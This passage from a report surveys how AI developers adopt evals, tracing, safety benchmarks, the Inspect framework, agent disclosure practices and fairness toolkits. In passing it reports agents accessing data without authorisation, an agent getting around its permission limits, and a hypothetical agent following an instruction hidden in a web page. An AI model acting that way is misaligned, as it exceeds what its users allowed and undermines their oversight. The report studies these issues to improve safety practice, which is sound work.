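Pan and colleagues have less commercial interest in the answer than the vendors do. They work mostly at universities, with some at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They collected 306 survey responses between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users. Only 86 of the responses described agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the one about evaluation methods.

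Of those 31 respondents, 23 (74.2%) used human review, 16 (51.6%) used a language model as a judge, 13 (41.9%) used fixed rules and 12 (38.7%) checked answers against reference material. According to the paper's abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could pick several methods, so their answers show only that they used human review. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using it could easily be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

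Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live product and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. This is hard to reconcile with LangChain's finding that 52.4% of respondents ran offline evals, especially since most of the interviewed teams worked at well-established companies. Some of those respondents may have counted a handful of saved prompts as an offline eval.

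The interviewed teams gave several reasons for not having a benchmark:

- Some fields have no public data to start from. Teams working on insurance underwriting had to write their test cases by hand with experts.
- A team that builds voice agents customises each one with the client's own tools, products and dialogue, so it would need a new test set for every client.
- Three teams had tried to fit agents into the automatic tests that they ran on their other software, and struggled because the same input can produce different outputs.
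- The real result may come too late to be useful. An insurance agent's mistakes show up as financial losses or as delays in approving patients' treatment.

Human review can also stop a mistake before it does damage, which an offline eval can't do. One agent in the study diagnoses faults in computer systems and suggests repairs, but an engineer decides whether to carry them out. About half of the deployed agents in the survey served the company's own employees, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. If an expert already approves every action, a separate test set adds less, and skipping it may be reasonable.

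Having people review every answer becomes too expensive as use grows. Some of the interviewed teams had a language model score every answer, sent the low-scoring ones to experts, and had experts check a fixed share of the others, such as 5%. These spot checks are much better at finding common quality problems than rare safety problems. Suppose the model gives acceptable scores to 10,000 of an agent's runs, and experts check 500 of them. If one run in ten contains a clumsy or incomplete answer, the experts will see about 50 of these. If one run in a thousand includes a dangerous action, there are ten such runs, and the experts have only about a 40% chance of seeing even one.

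Agents have meanwhile gained more power to cause damage. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents a survey of 1,048 people by the investment firm Amplify Partners with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Among respondents who build with agents, the share who let agents change data, not just read it, rose from 52% to 89% in a year. The main controls were human approval and limits on what the agent may do. The most common evaluation method was informal "vibe review", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem good. Respondents named evaluation more often than any other problem with their software tools, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to be why these developers skip formal evals.

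### Monitoring before language-model agents

An earlier survey dates from 2021, when companies mostly used AI for predictions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. It found that 51% of respondents did not monitor their models after deployment, down from 67% a year earlier, according to *Irresponsible AI*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The market research firm Corinium surveyed 100 senior data and analytics executives for the original report, *The State of Responsible AI* (2021). According to the summary, their companies each had revenue of at least $100 million a year. FICO, which sells credit scores and analytics software, paid for the work.

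When FICO (2021) announced the results, it emphasised a different figure, that only 20% actively monitored their models in production "for fairness and ethics". Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, gives the same figure in *It’s 2021. Do You Know What Your AI Is Doing?* (2021), but later drops the qualifier and says that only 20% monitor AI in production. If 51% did no monitoring, 49% did some, so Zoldi's shorter version understates monitoring by more than half.

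The previous year's figure has a similar problem. FICO's *5 Key Research Findings on Enterprise Artificial Intelligence* says that 33% of respondents monitored their models in production. FICO described the other 67% in its 2020 announcement as not monitoring for "continued accuracy and ethical treatment", which is a narrower claim. Some of the improvement from 67% to 51% may therefore come from a change in the question.

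These figures and LangChain's 94% don't show that monitoring rose from half of companies to nearly all of them. FICO's respondents were executives at large companies, while about half of LangChain's worked at small ones. Monitoring a loan model also means checking whether its predictions are getting worse, and a company could record every step its agent takes without doing this kind of check.

Interviews from the same period help explain why so many companies did not monitor. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning models in production, for uses including chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. Most of their systems had basic checks, such as whether a value was missing or out of range. More advanced monitoring was harder because somebody had to decide when a change was bad enough to trigger an alert.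 One engineer at a cloud computing company said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the thresholds for alerts. Another, who worked in finance, tracked changes in the data mainly to explain any drop in performance, and doubted that this could prevent a problem.

Evals are harder to set up than traces for the same reason. Recording a number is easy, but deciding which values are acceptable takes knowledge of the product.

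Evaluation took regular work by specific people. At one small company, three people met every week to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected more data similar to those cases. Self-driving car companies had separate teams for this. At a retailer, by contrast, the engineers working on one model each had a slightly different copy of the evaluation code, which made problems hard to trace until the company standardised it.

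The engineers often preferred a quick fix to a better test. One team's customer-service chatbot sometimes made up opening hours, so the team built its own guardrail, which blocked every suggested reply that contained a time.

Shankar and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and through online groups for machine-learning operations, so their interviewees probably cared about monitoring more than most. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the study, says the researchers' goal was to develop better monitoring and debugging tools. The main themes had emerged by the 16th of the 18 interviews, which suggests that the list of difficulties is fairly complete for this kind of engineer. The sample is too small to show how common each difficulty is.

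The Monte Carlo survey offers some evidence that it matters who is responsible for an agent's failures. Where only the engineering team was accountable, 63% of engineers and architects had found an agent accessing data or systems without authorisation, and 70% expected to substantially rebuild what they had deployed. Where engineers and managers explicitly shared accountability, the figures were 39% and 22%. This fits the explanation that safety tools go unused when nobody is responsible for them, but companies that share accountability may just be more careful in general. Sekuj also gives the same 63% and 70% for people who had deployed agents before they felt ready, so one of the pairs may be an error.

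### How much of this concerns safety

None of the surveys of agent developers reports how many evals test for harm, so developers' stated concerns are the best available evidence. About a third of LangChain's respondents named quality as the main barrier to putting agents into production. LangChain defines quality as accuracy, relevance and consistency, as well as keeping to the right tone and company policy. Slow responses came second, at 20%. At organisations with more than 2,000 employees, security was the second-largest concern (24.9%). In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 37.9% said their top challenge was technical, such as reliability, compared with 17.2% for compliance and 3.4% for governance. Yaron's respondents paid most attention to quality when monitoring live products, followed by cost.

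Most tracing and evaluation is therefore probably for making the product work, though the same eval often checks safety too. Anthropic's example of an eval for a customer-service agent checks whether the agent showed empathy, verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. The last two checks protect against fraud. Developers answering a survey question about "evals" can't specify which kind of check they mean. Few probably mean public benchmarks for safety, since Pan and colleagues found that public benchmarks of any kind rarely fit a company's own tasks.

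Only FICO's survey allows a rough estimate of how many of the companies that monitored their models checked for fairness and ethics. If 49% monitored their models and 20% did so for fairness and ethics, the share was about two in five. The estimate relies on a second-hand figure and on executives' descriptions of their own companies, and it predates companies' use of language-model agents.

Besides using tracing and evals, developers protect users by restricting what agents can do. Among the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, six let their agents read data but not change it, and three ran them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. Another team tried to give each agent the same permissions as the person using it, but the agent could sometimes get around them. A survey of safety tools would miss these precautions, and the read-only rule may well prevent more harm than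 a guardrail library.

Tracing is common and guardrail libraries are not, as the externality explanation predicts. But tracing is also easier to set up than most safety tools and gives engineers output they can look at straight away, so this pattern is only weak evidence for that explanation.

### The case for shipping without formal evals

Some developers think formal evals are overrated. In *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit*, the blogger hacktrace argues that the best-funded eval companies all sell more or less the same features, and that these don't solve the hard part. Labelling examples is tedious and takes specialised knowledge, while engineers want to build things. Numerical scores also rarely capture whether a product feels good to use. The post recommends building an in-house quality assurance function instead, so its argument is more against buying eval software than against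 testing.

The complaint about products has some support. Fewer than a third of the 95 teams in Cleanlab's survey were satisfied with their observability and guardrail tools, and most evaluated their agents with methods they had built themselves. Cleanlab sells software for making AI more reliable, so it had a reason to publicise this dissatisfaction. Nearly half of the teams were looking at alternatives, and over 60% planned to improve observability within a year. Poor quality seems to have led teams to look for better tools rather than give up on using them.

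The sceptics' best example comes from Anthropic's guide, which is meant to promote evals. Anthropic says that teams can get surprisingly far by testing manually, using the product themselves and relying on intuition. It started that way with its own coding agent, Claude Code, making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow qualities such as how concisely the agent wrote, and then for habits such as making code needlessly complicated. The team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, also waited until its agent was widely used, then built an eval system in three months.

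Waiting to build a test set can make sense because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that people can see without one. The product may also change too fast for tests to keep up. In Cleanlab's survey, 70% of companies in regulated industries rebuilt the software behind their agents at least every three months. A test set that checks how the agent works and takes six months to write could be out of date before it is finished. Tests that only check the result, such as whether a refund appears in the database, should still work after a rebuild.

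The main reply is that informal testing stops working as a product grows. Users report that the agent has got worse, and the team can't tell whether they are right or whether a fix for one problem has caused another. Anthropic adds that teams with evals can upgrade to a new model in days, instead of the weeks of testing needed without them. Teams often have new models to test. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data used three or more models, and 17% had adopted Claude Sonnet 4.6 within a month of its release. Design changes are also hard to judge without evals. *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of adding a fact-checking agent to a system that researches and writes reports. Without an efficient way to grade the reports, it is hard to know whether the new agent improves them.

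Supporters of evals acknowledge that they take a lot of work. Willison, in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, calls a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and ones whose developers just hope for the best. The post quotes the consultant Hamel Husain, who says that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80% of development time on projects he had worked on. Husain regards this work as a normal part of development, like debugging, but a small company could reasonably see the time it takes as a reason to wait. He and Shreya Shankar, who co-led the interviews with machine-learning engineers, also teach a paid course on evals and wrote a book, *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026).

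The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. They disagree mostly about how much a team should invest in fixed tests before it has many users. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* argues that a reliable product needs a way to estimate quality before release, signals from real use and a process for fixing problems. Steve's *Eval Theatre*, whose two writers say they have shipped more than fifty AI products for businesses, doesn't reject testing before release either. Anthropic's guide also recommends combining evals with monitoring and user feedback.

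Shipping first is a weak approach to safety because it depends on somebody noticing failures and reporting them. A programmer usually notices quickly when a coding agent breaks a file. But if an insurer's agent misreads a form and delays a patient's treatment, the patient may never learn that an agent was involved, and so has no reason to complain to the team that built it.

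## Safety evaluations: frameworks, benchmarks and published results

Somebody has to write a test to find a harm that no customer will report. Researchers have published many such tests as safety benchmarks, and free software can run them. The software has become popular with organisations whose main work is testing AI models. Product teams use the benchmarks less, and few companies that sell AI agents publish any safety results.

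### How an Inspect evaluation works

The best-known free framework for safety testing is Inspect, which dates from May 2024. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* explains it with a small example, a test of whether a model can keep track of what different people know. In one item, Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry, and the model has to say where they were at the beginning. The eval has three parts:

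- The dataset is a table. Each row has an input, such as the story about the boots, and a target, which is either the right answer ("bathtub") or guidance for the grader.
- The solver produces the model's answer. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply. The example chains three solvers together, so that the model reasons step by step, answers, and then criticises its own answer.
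- The scorer grades the final answer. It can compare the text with the target, but in this example a language model does the grading, because the answers are likely to be wordy.

A task combines the three parts, and the developer runs it with a one-line command that names the task file and the model. The developer can test another company's model by changing the model name. Inspect saves a log, so the developer can read individual answers afterwards.

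Nothing in this design is specific to safety, so whether a task is a safety test depends on its dataset and scorer. The solver can also be a whole agent, including one built with LangChain, and Inspect can run the agent's code in a sandbox. The choice of solver matters a lot when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that can't break into a computer in a single reply may manage it as an agent with a terminal and a hundred attempts. A low score with a simple solver is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless.

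### Why evaluators adopted Inspect

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, despite several drawbacks. Moving its old evals could take weeks, and it would have less say over the design and wait longer for new features. A framework for everybody would also be more complicated than one that did only what Apollo needed.

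Apollo chose Inspect partly because of the team behind it. The developers often answered difficult questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features by the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also expected to get features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents. Finally, rewriting its evals for partners who used other frameworks had been painful. This last reason gets stronger with every organisation that adopts Inspect, which is the imitation effect in the Bass model.

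Other evaluators seem to have reasoned similarly. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) lists Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok among the large AI labs that adopted Inspect. That list is second-hand, but the UK AI Security Institute also lists tools that other organisations have made for use with Inspect. They include Anthropic's Petri, which tests models for misaligned behaviour in automatically generated scenarios, and Docent, which the research group Transluce made for searching agent transcripts.

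Inspect also had an unusually experienced developer. JJ Allaire, founder of the company behind the popular statistics program RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical at the Institute. Allaire's PyPI account lists 15 packages, 13 of them for Inspect or Petri. Few academic benchmarks get nearly this much upkeep.

Inspect's known users are nearly all organisations with staff whose job is to evaluate models. An insurer that uses an AI agent to handle claims may have nobody who does this, and Inspect's few million downloads a month don't show how many such companies use it. Its success therefore shows that a free safety tool can spread quickly among people who already have to evaluate models, but it is much weaker evidence about practitioners in general.

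### Getting a safety benchmark to run

A team that wants a ready-made safety test often has to start from code released with a research paper. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked how well that code works. It searched for every benchmark paper published between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the start of November 2024 on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads) or hallucination (invented facts).

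The study found 31 benchmarks. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the example scripts on a powerful server, with a four-hour limit, and the study counted the better result. The manual testing took more than 220 hours. Twelve of the benchmarks (39%) ran as published, nine ran only after changes, three did not run, and seven had no public code. Only five (16%) had a flawless installation guide. Even when the scripts worked, testers who knew the field took about two hours on average to debug and run them.

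Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of the repositories need changes before they can run. That figure is too high because it includes seven benchmarks that had no code. Of the 24 that had code, half ran as published.

The most common faults were file paths that existed only on the original researcher's computer and mismatched versions of software libraries. Some benchmarks, for instance, were written for an old, unspecified version of OpenAI's library. When this broke the scripts, one tester rewrote the calls to OpenAI's models, while the other wrote a compatibility layer or altered the library itself. Both fixes worked, but two companies that report scores on the same benchmark may have run different code without knowing it.

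Benchmark papers still did better than other research on the same subjects. Chu and colleagues found that 87% of the benchmark papers had a public repository, compared with 44% of 382 non-benchmark papers. The benchmark code also scored slightly higher on an automated check of coding standards and was updated more often. Its faults seem typical of research code. The study didn't test capability benchmarks, which may be just as hard to run, so its results can't explain why safety tools in particular spread slowly.

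Inspect removes some of this effort. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it comes with more than 200 pre-built evals ready to run on any model. These evals need upkeep, and Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, says in *inspect-evals 0.22.0* that it now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can add a listing that points to their own copy of an eval, which presumably leaves them to maintain it.

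### Citations as a measure of use

Chu and colleagues also studied which benchmarks people adopt. No central record of adoption exists, so they used citation density, the average number of citations a paper gets per day, excluding self-citations. Papers with runnable code had a higher citation density than papers without accessible code (p = 0.004), and so did papers whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005). Papers whose code needed changes did not differ significantly from those without accessible code. Scores for coding standards had no significant correlation with citations.

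The study's significant results compare working code with no code. It found no significant difference between code that ran as published and code that needed fixing, so it does not show that fixing the code would win a benchmark more users. Citations also rose with the prominence of the best-known author (a correlation of 0.71 with that author's h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone). Well-known researchers may have more help with their code as well as more readers, and these effects are hard to separate with only 31 papers.

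The bigger problem is that citations are weak evidence of what practitioners use. A researcher can cite a benchmark in a list of related work, or to criticise it, without ever running it, while an engineer at a bank can run it every night and never write a paper. Citations mostly measure awareness, the first of Rogers's steps, and they measure it among researchers rather than practitioners. Even GitHub stars, which engineers can also give, correlated only moderately with citations (0.47, both measured per day).

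### Why product teams write their own tests

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. For researchers, a better score was often enough, since it could get a paper published. People in product and policy usually wanted more evidence before making a decision that would affect the public.

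A benchmark score can show a clinic which of two models is safer, but the clinic also needs to know how many of its own patients would get a dangerous answer. Suppose the models give dangerous answers to 2% and 4% of a benchmark's questions about drug doses. If the clinic's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and one in 500 includes such a question, the better model gives a dangerous answer about once every two and a half months. If one conversation in ten does, it gives 20 a month. Both estimates assume that patients ask questions like the benchmark's. A researcher working on medical benchmarks told Hardy and colleagues that the usual multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how models perform in clinical settings.

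A particular difficulty with safety is that companies define it differently. One interviewee who built tests for safety features couldn't use public benchmarks because the safety policy was specific to the company. A dating app and a children's homework helper, for example, would both want to limit sexual content, but they would set different limits.

Hardy and colleagues interpret the interviews using a theory that people adopt a technology if they expect it to help them, find it easy to use, see that people who matter to them use it, and have the support they need. Public benchmarks did well on all of these conditions except the first. The finding that they are easy to use fits poorly with the two hours that Chu and colleagues' testers needed, but Hardy's interviewees seem to have had better-known benchmarks in mind, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, which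 "everyone uses".

People who build safety benchmarks give much the same account. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them, four of whom worked in industry. Those in industry evaluated their own companies' systems with user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour) rather than published benchmarks. If poor quality explains slow adoption, experts should be among the first to give up on a tool, as these developers describe doing. Five people, most of them from the researchers' own networks, can't show how common this is.

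The developers also had little reason to improve their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, and presented it at a conference. That developer had planned to maintain it, but never found out whether anybody was using it and lost the incentive. Only one of the five updated a benchmark regularly.

Public benchmarks need maintenance because they become less useful over time. Once the questions are online, AI companies may collect them as training data, and a model can then answer them correctly without being any safer. For this reason, one developer gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. Companies also keep their own tests secret because of this concern, as one of Hardy's interviewees did.

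A framework becomes more useful as more people use it, because they can share evals and report faults to the maintainers. Popularity also makes a benchmark's scores easier to compare, but it makes the questions more likely to leak and gives companies more reason to train for the test. This difference is probably a large part of why Inspect, a framework, spread when many safety benchmarks did not. Inspect's users can also bring their own questions, so they don't have to accept anyone else's definition of harm.

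The interviews suggest that effort isn't the main obstacle, and that ready-to-run collections such as Inspect's would do only a little to bring product teams back to public benchmarks, since a benchmark that is easy to run may still contain the wrong questions. But a company that writes its own safety test also decides which harms to look for and what counts as passing, and outsiders can't check these decisions unless the company publishes them.

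### What agent developers publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what was public about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 items of information on each agent, including eight on safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, they found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on those eight items (56%). For the other items, such as prices and technical features, the share works out at about 8%.

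Agents for businesses had the largest share of missing safety information (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat products (44%). The index has information on all eight points for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For several others, they relied on an evaluation of the underlying model, which can miss risks that arise when the model uses tools. A model may refuse to write a phishing email in a chat window, but still follow an instruction hidden in a web page once it has a browser and access to the user's inbox. Whether it does depends on which tools it has and when it must ask for permission, both of which the agent's developer decides.

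Capability results were only slightly more common. Capability benchmark scores were published for nine of the 30 agents, and internal safety results for five. The lack of safety results therefore partly reflects a general lack of published test results.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems at the end of 2024. The two editions can be compared roughly.

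| Published information | End of 2024 (67 systems) | End of 2025 (30 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety results | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Outside safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

The higher percentages for 2025 don't show that developers became more open. The earlier edition included 18 academic projects and many small systems, while the later one covered only prominent products, mostly from large companies. Five systems had internal safety results in each edition.

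### "Not published" and "not done"

Some of the 135 gaps may be precautions that companies took but didn't publicly document. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. They used only public sources and did no testing. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

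Some companies test without publishing the results. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but released neither the methods nor the findings. The interviews by Hardy, Li and their colleagues also describe internal safety tests that outsiders never see. Since HubSpot's agents were tested, anywhere from none to 24 of the 25 agents without published internal safety results may have gone untested.

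Companies can have good reasons for keeping safety test results private. Publishing the questions would spoil the test, and a detailed list of failures could help attackers. But a company whose agent got alarming results would also keep them private, and customers can't tell that company from a careful one.

Customers probably don't penalise silence very much, since developers have published no safety results for 25 of 30 agents. If customers assumed the worst about every silent developer, those with decent results would publish them to stand out, and those with middling results would follow, until only the developers with the worst results stayed silent. Another possible explanation is that most of the results are bad, or that most of the tests don't exist.

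### Whether disclosure pays

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the best attempt to measure the reward for disclosure. It studied model cards, documents that describe how developers trained a model, what it is for and where it fails. Of the 74,970 models it examined on Hugging Face as of October 2022, 32,111 had cards, or 43% (the paper also gives 44.2%, which doesn't match its own counts). Two of the researchers worked for Hugging Face, which encourages developers to write cards.

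About 74% of the cards had a section on training, 17% on limitations and 15% on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller review of 100 cards, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, but the cards still had large gaps in safety-related categories.

Environmental impact was the rarest section in Liang and colleagues' data. Only 639 of 32,111 model cards had one, and in 542 of these the text matched a template from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. That leaves 97 cards that covered the subject without the template. The section was one of only two that became more common over time, which suggests that a default can get information published when hardly anyone would write it by hand. This works for carbon emissions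 because software can estimate them during training, but a tool can't fill in results for a safety test that nobody ran.

The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, or about 13 times as many downloads per model as those without. Most of that difference can't be an effect of the cards, because developers with popular models have more reason to write them. Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 42 fairly popular models with little or no documentation. One of the researchers wrote a detailed card for each model, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

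The researchers uploaded the model cards in two batches, a week apart, and the results differed. Average downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Across all 42 models, the average increase was about 12%, nearly all of it from the later batch.

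Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, and would have affected the comparison group too. Chance seems at least as likely. A few models with unusual growth could greatly shift the average for a group of 16, and a few automated systems can inflate any download count.

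Even if the 29% increase in downloads is real, it may have little to do with safety. The new cards averaged nearly 600 words, and a standard card explains how to start using a model as well as its limitations. Developers may have downloaded the models because the cards explained how to use them. To learn whether safety disclosure increases downloads, researchers would need to give some models a full card and others the same card without the limitations and test results.

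Hardy and colleagues' interviewees often ruled out a model because of a poor benchmark score, but rarely chose one because of a good score alone. If buyers treat safety results the same way, a developer risks losing customers by publishing bad results and gains little by publishing good ones.

In the table above, half of the 2025 agents had a published safety framework, but only a sixth had published internal results. Concern for reputation could explain this difference. François and colleagues regard reputation as a key motive for safety work where regulation is still unsettled. A framework helps a company's reputation without the risk of a bad score, so companies concerned mainly with reputation would tend to publish one and withhold their results unless a large customer or a law requires disclosure.

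## Fairness toolkits from 2018 to 2025

Researchers have studied fairness toolkits for longer than almost any other kind of AI safety tool. Google, IBM and Microsoft began releasing them around 2018, and by 2025 many practitioners had described their use of the toolkits in interviews and surveys. Researchers can use these accounts to follow the adoption of a safety tool over several years, although the early figures are rough.

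### What the toolkits do

A company that tests its own AI system has to decide what counts as passing. Fairness toolkits make testing easier because they include ready-made metrics, but the company still has to choose which metrics to use.

IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) offers a particularly wide choice of tools. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that it has more than 71 metrics for detecting bias and nine algorithms for reducing it. Some of the algorithms change the training data, for example by giving more weight to certain people's records. Others change how the model learns or adjust its decisions afterwards.

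Microsoft's Fairlearn, now a community project, also has metrics, algorithms and a detailed user guide. Google's What-If Tool is more visual. A user can change one detail about a loan applicant, such as their age, and see whether the model's decision changes.

IBM recommends AIF360 only for decisions that allocate something or assess a risk, and only for comparing well-defined groups. A bank can use it to compare loan approvals for men and women. It is much less useful for checking whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in dialect, because the chatbot makes no yes-or-no decisions to count.

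### How two metrics can disagree about one model

Suppose a school uses a model to choose students for extra tutoring, and later finds out which students really needed it.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 100 | 100 |
| Students who need tutoring | 60 | 30 |
| Chosen, and need tutoring | 48 | 24 |
| Chosen, but don't need tutoring | 2 | 1 |
| Share of all students chosen | 50% | 25% |
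| Share of students in need chosen | 80% | 80% |

Demographic parity compares the share of all boys chosen with the share of all girls chosen. The model scores badly on this metric because boys are twice as likely as girls to get a place. (The ratio of the two shares, here 0.5, is often called disparate impact.) Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among students who need tutoring. The model scores perfectly on this metric because it chooses 80% of these students in both groups.

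The metrics disagree because more boys than girls need help. Let b be the share of a group that needs tutoring, t the share of those students that the model chooses, and f the share of the other students that it chooses. The share of the whole group that it chooses is then

s = tb + f(1 − b).

The model chooses 48 of the 60 boys who need tutoring and 2 of the 40 who don't, which is 50% of all boys. Equal opportunity requires it to choose the same share of girls who need tutoring as of boys who need it. Demographic parity requires it to choose the same share of all girls as of all boys. If the share of students who need tutoring differs between the groups, the model can only meet both requirements by choosing different shares of the girls and boys who don't need it. To do this while still choosing 50 boys, it would have to choose 26 of the 70 girls who don't need tutoring, compared with 2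 of the 40 boys who don't.

A toolkit can calculate both metrics in seconds, but somebody who knows the school has to judge which one to use. If the school's records of who needs help are accurate, equal opportunity seems the better choice. But if teachers tend to overlook girls who are struggling, the true number of girls in need is higher than 30, and the gap in places may be a sign of real unfairness.

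### Anaconda's surveys

The earliest large surveys on the subject come from Anaconda, which supplies Python software for data science. It recruited respondents through social media and its email list, and offered them entry into a prize draw. In *2020 State of Data Science* (2020), 1,216 people answered a question about whether their data science team was working on bias or on explaining its models' decisions, and 2,135 answered a similar question in *2021 State of Data Science* (2021).

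| Answer | Fairness, 2020 | Fairness, 2021 | Explainability, 2020 | Explainability, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in place | 15% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Planned within 12 months | 23% | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| No plan | 39% | 30% | 27% | 31% |
| Don't know | 24% | 30% | 19% | 27% |

Even the 15% overstates the use of fairness toolkits. In 2020 Anaconda also asked what kind of fairness or explainability solution people had or planned. Of the 901 who answered, half chose open-source tools, 38% something built in-house and 12% a commercial product. If the same proportions apply to the fairness solutions already in place, 7% or 8% of respondents worked somewhere that used an open-source fairness tool.

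With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 15% to 10%. But the two years aren't strictly comparable, partly because Anaconda changed the wording. In 2020 the top answer was that the team had implemented "a solution", and in 2021 that it had implemented "at least one step". The new wording makes the fall more puzzling, since one step is easier to claim than a solution. When Anaconda (2021) announced the later results, it still described the 10% as having implemented a solution.

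The mix of respondents also changed. Across the whole survey, data scientists were the largest group in 2020 but only 11% in 2021, when Anaconda added jobs such as cloud engineer to its list. Cloud engineers may not know what their company's data scientists do about bias, which could be why more people answered "I don't know". Even excluding those answers, the share with something in place fell from about 19% to 14%.

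Anaconda suggested that the pandemic might be responsible, because many companies that cut spending on data science had put projects on hold. Paused projects could explain why few new tools appeared, but they don't explain as well why teams would have dropped tools they already had. A change in who answered the survey seems a more likely explanation.

In 2022 Anaconda replaced the question with a list of specific measures. Peter Wang, one of its founders, said in VentureBeat's *What are data scientists' biggest concerns?* (2022) that the company wanted to know which steps organisations were taking. Of 1,578 respondents in Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022), 31% said their organisation checked how it collected data against internal standards, 25% said it assessed datasets by hand and 19% said it ran statistical fairness tests. Another 24% reported no measures and 15% weren't sure.

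That leaves about 61% with at least one measure, six times the share that reported at least one step a year earlier. Companies can't have changed that quickly, so the jump is good evidence that the measured gap depends on how researchers ask, probably because people recognise their own practices more easily in a list. The 19% who ran statistical tests is the figure closest to toolkit use, but a team can also run such tests with its own code.

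Lack of concern about bias doesn't seem to be the main reason for these low figures. In both 2020 (27%) and 2021 (31%), respondents most often named the social effects of bias as the biggest problem in AI.

### Watching practitioners use the toolkits

Anaconda's surveys don't show whether the companies that addressed bias did it well. For a 2022 study, Deng and colleagues watched practitioners at work. Through personal contacts, they looked for people who had faced fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Of the 41 who responded, 11 completed the study.

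Each participant first used data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools to build a model that predicted which students needed tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they spent about 30 minutes exploring AIF360 and Fairlearn, chose one and tried to apply it to their model, thinking aloud as they went.

Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex. This often doesn't work, because the model can still infer a student's sex from other columns that differ between boys and girls. None of the seven considered whether other columns might stand in for a sensitive one. Removing the feature can even make outcomes more unequal, and a team that deletes the column altogether can't calculate either of the metrics in the tutoring example.

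The toolkits also influenced what some participants tried to predict. Seven had started with a regression model, which predicts a number such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts students into categories, after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. A yes-or-no prediction makes it harder to tell a student who is slightly behind from one who is in serious trouble, which matters when the school has few tutoring places. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the software.

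Most participants copied their code straight from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to think through the implications of the metrics and sensitive features in that code.

Beginners make mistakes with any new software, and a team with a month might have done better, but participants said they were short of time in their real jobs too. In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The survey was small, with 21 to 56 people answering each question. Many of them came through online groups interested in fairness, yet only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for it. Fifteen said it had none and 11 weren't sure.

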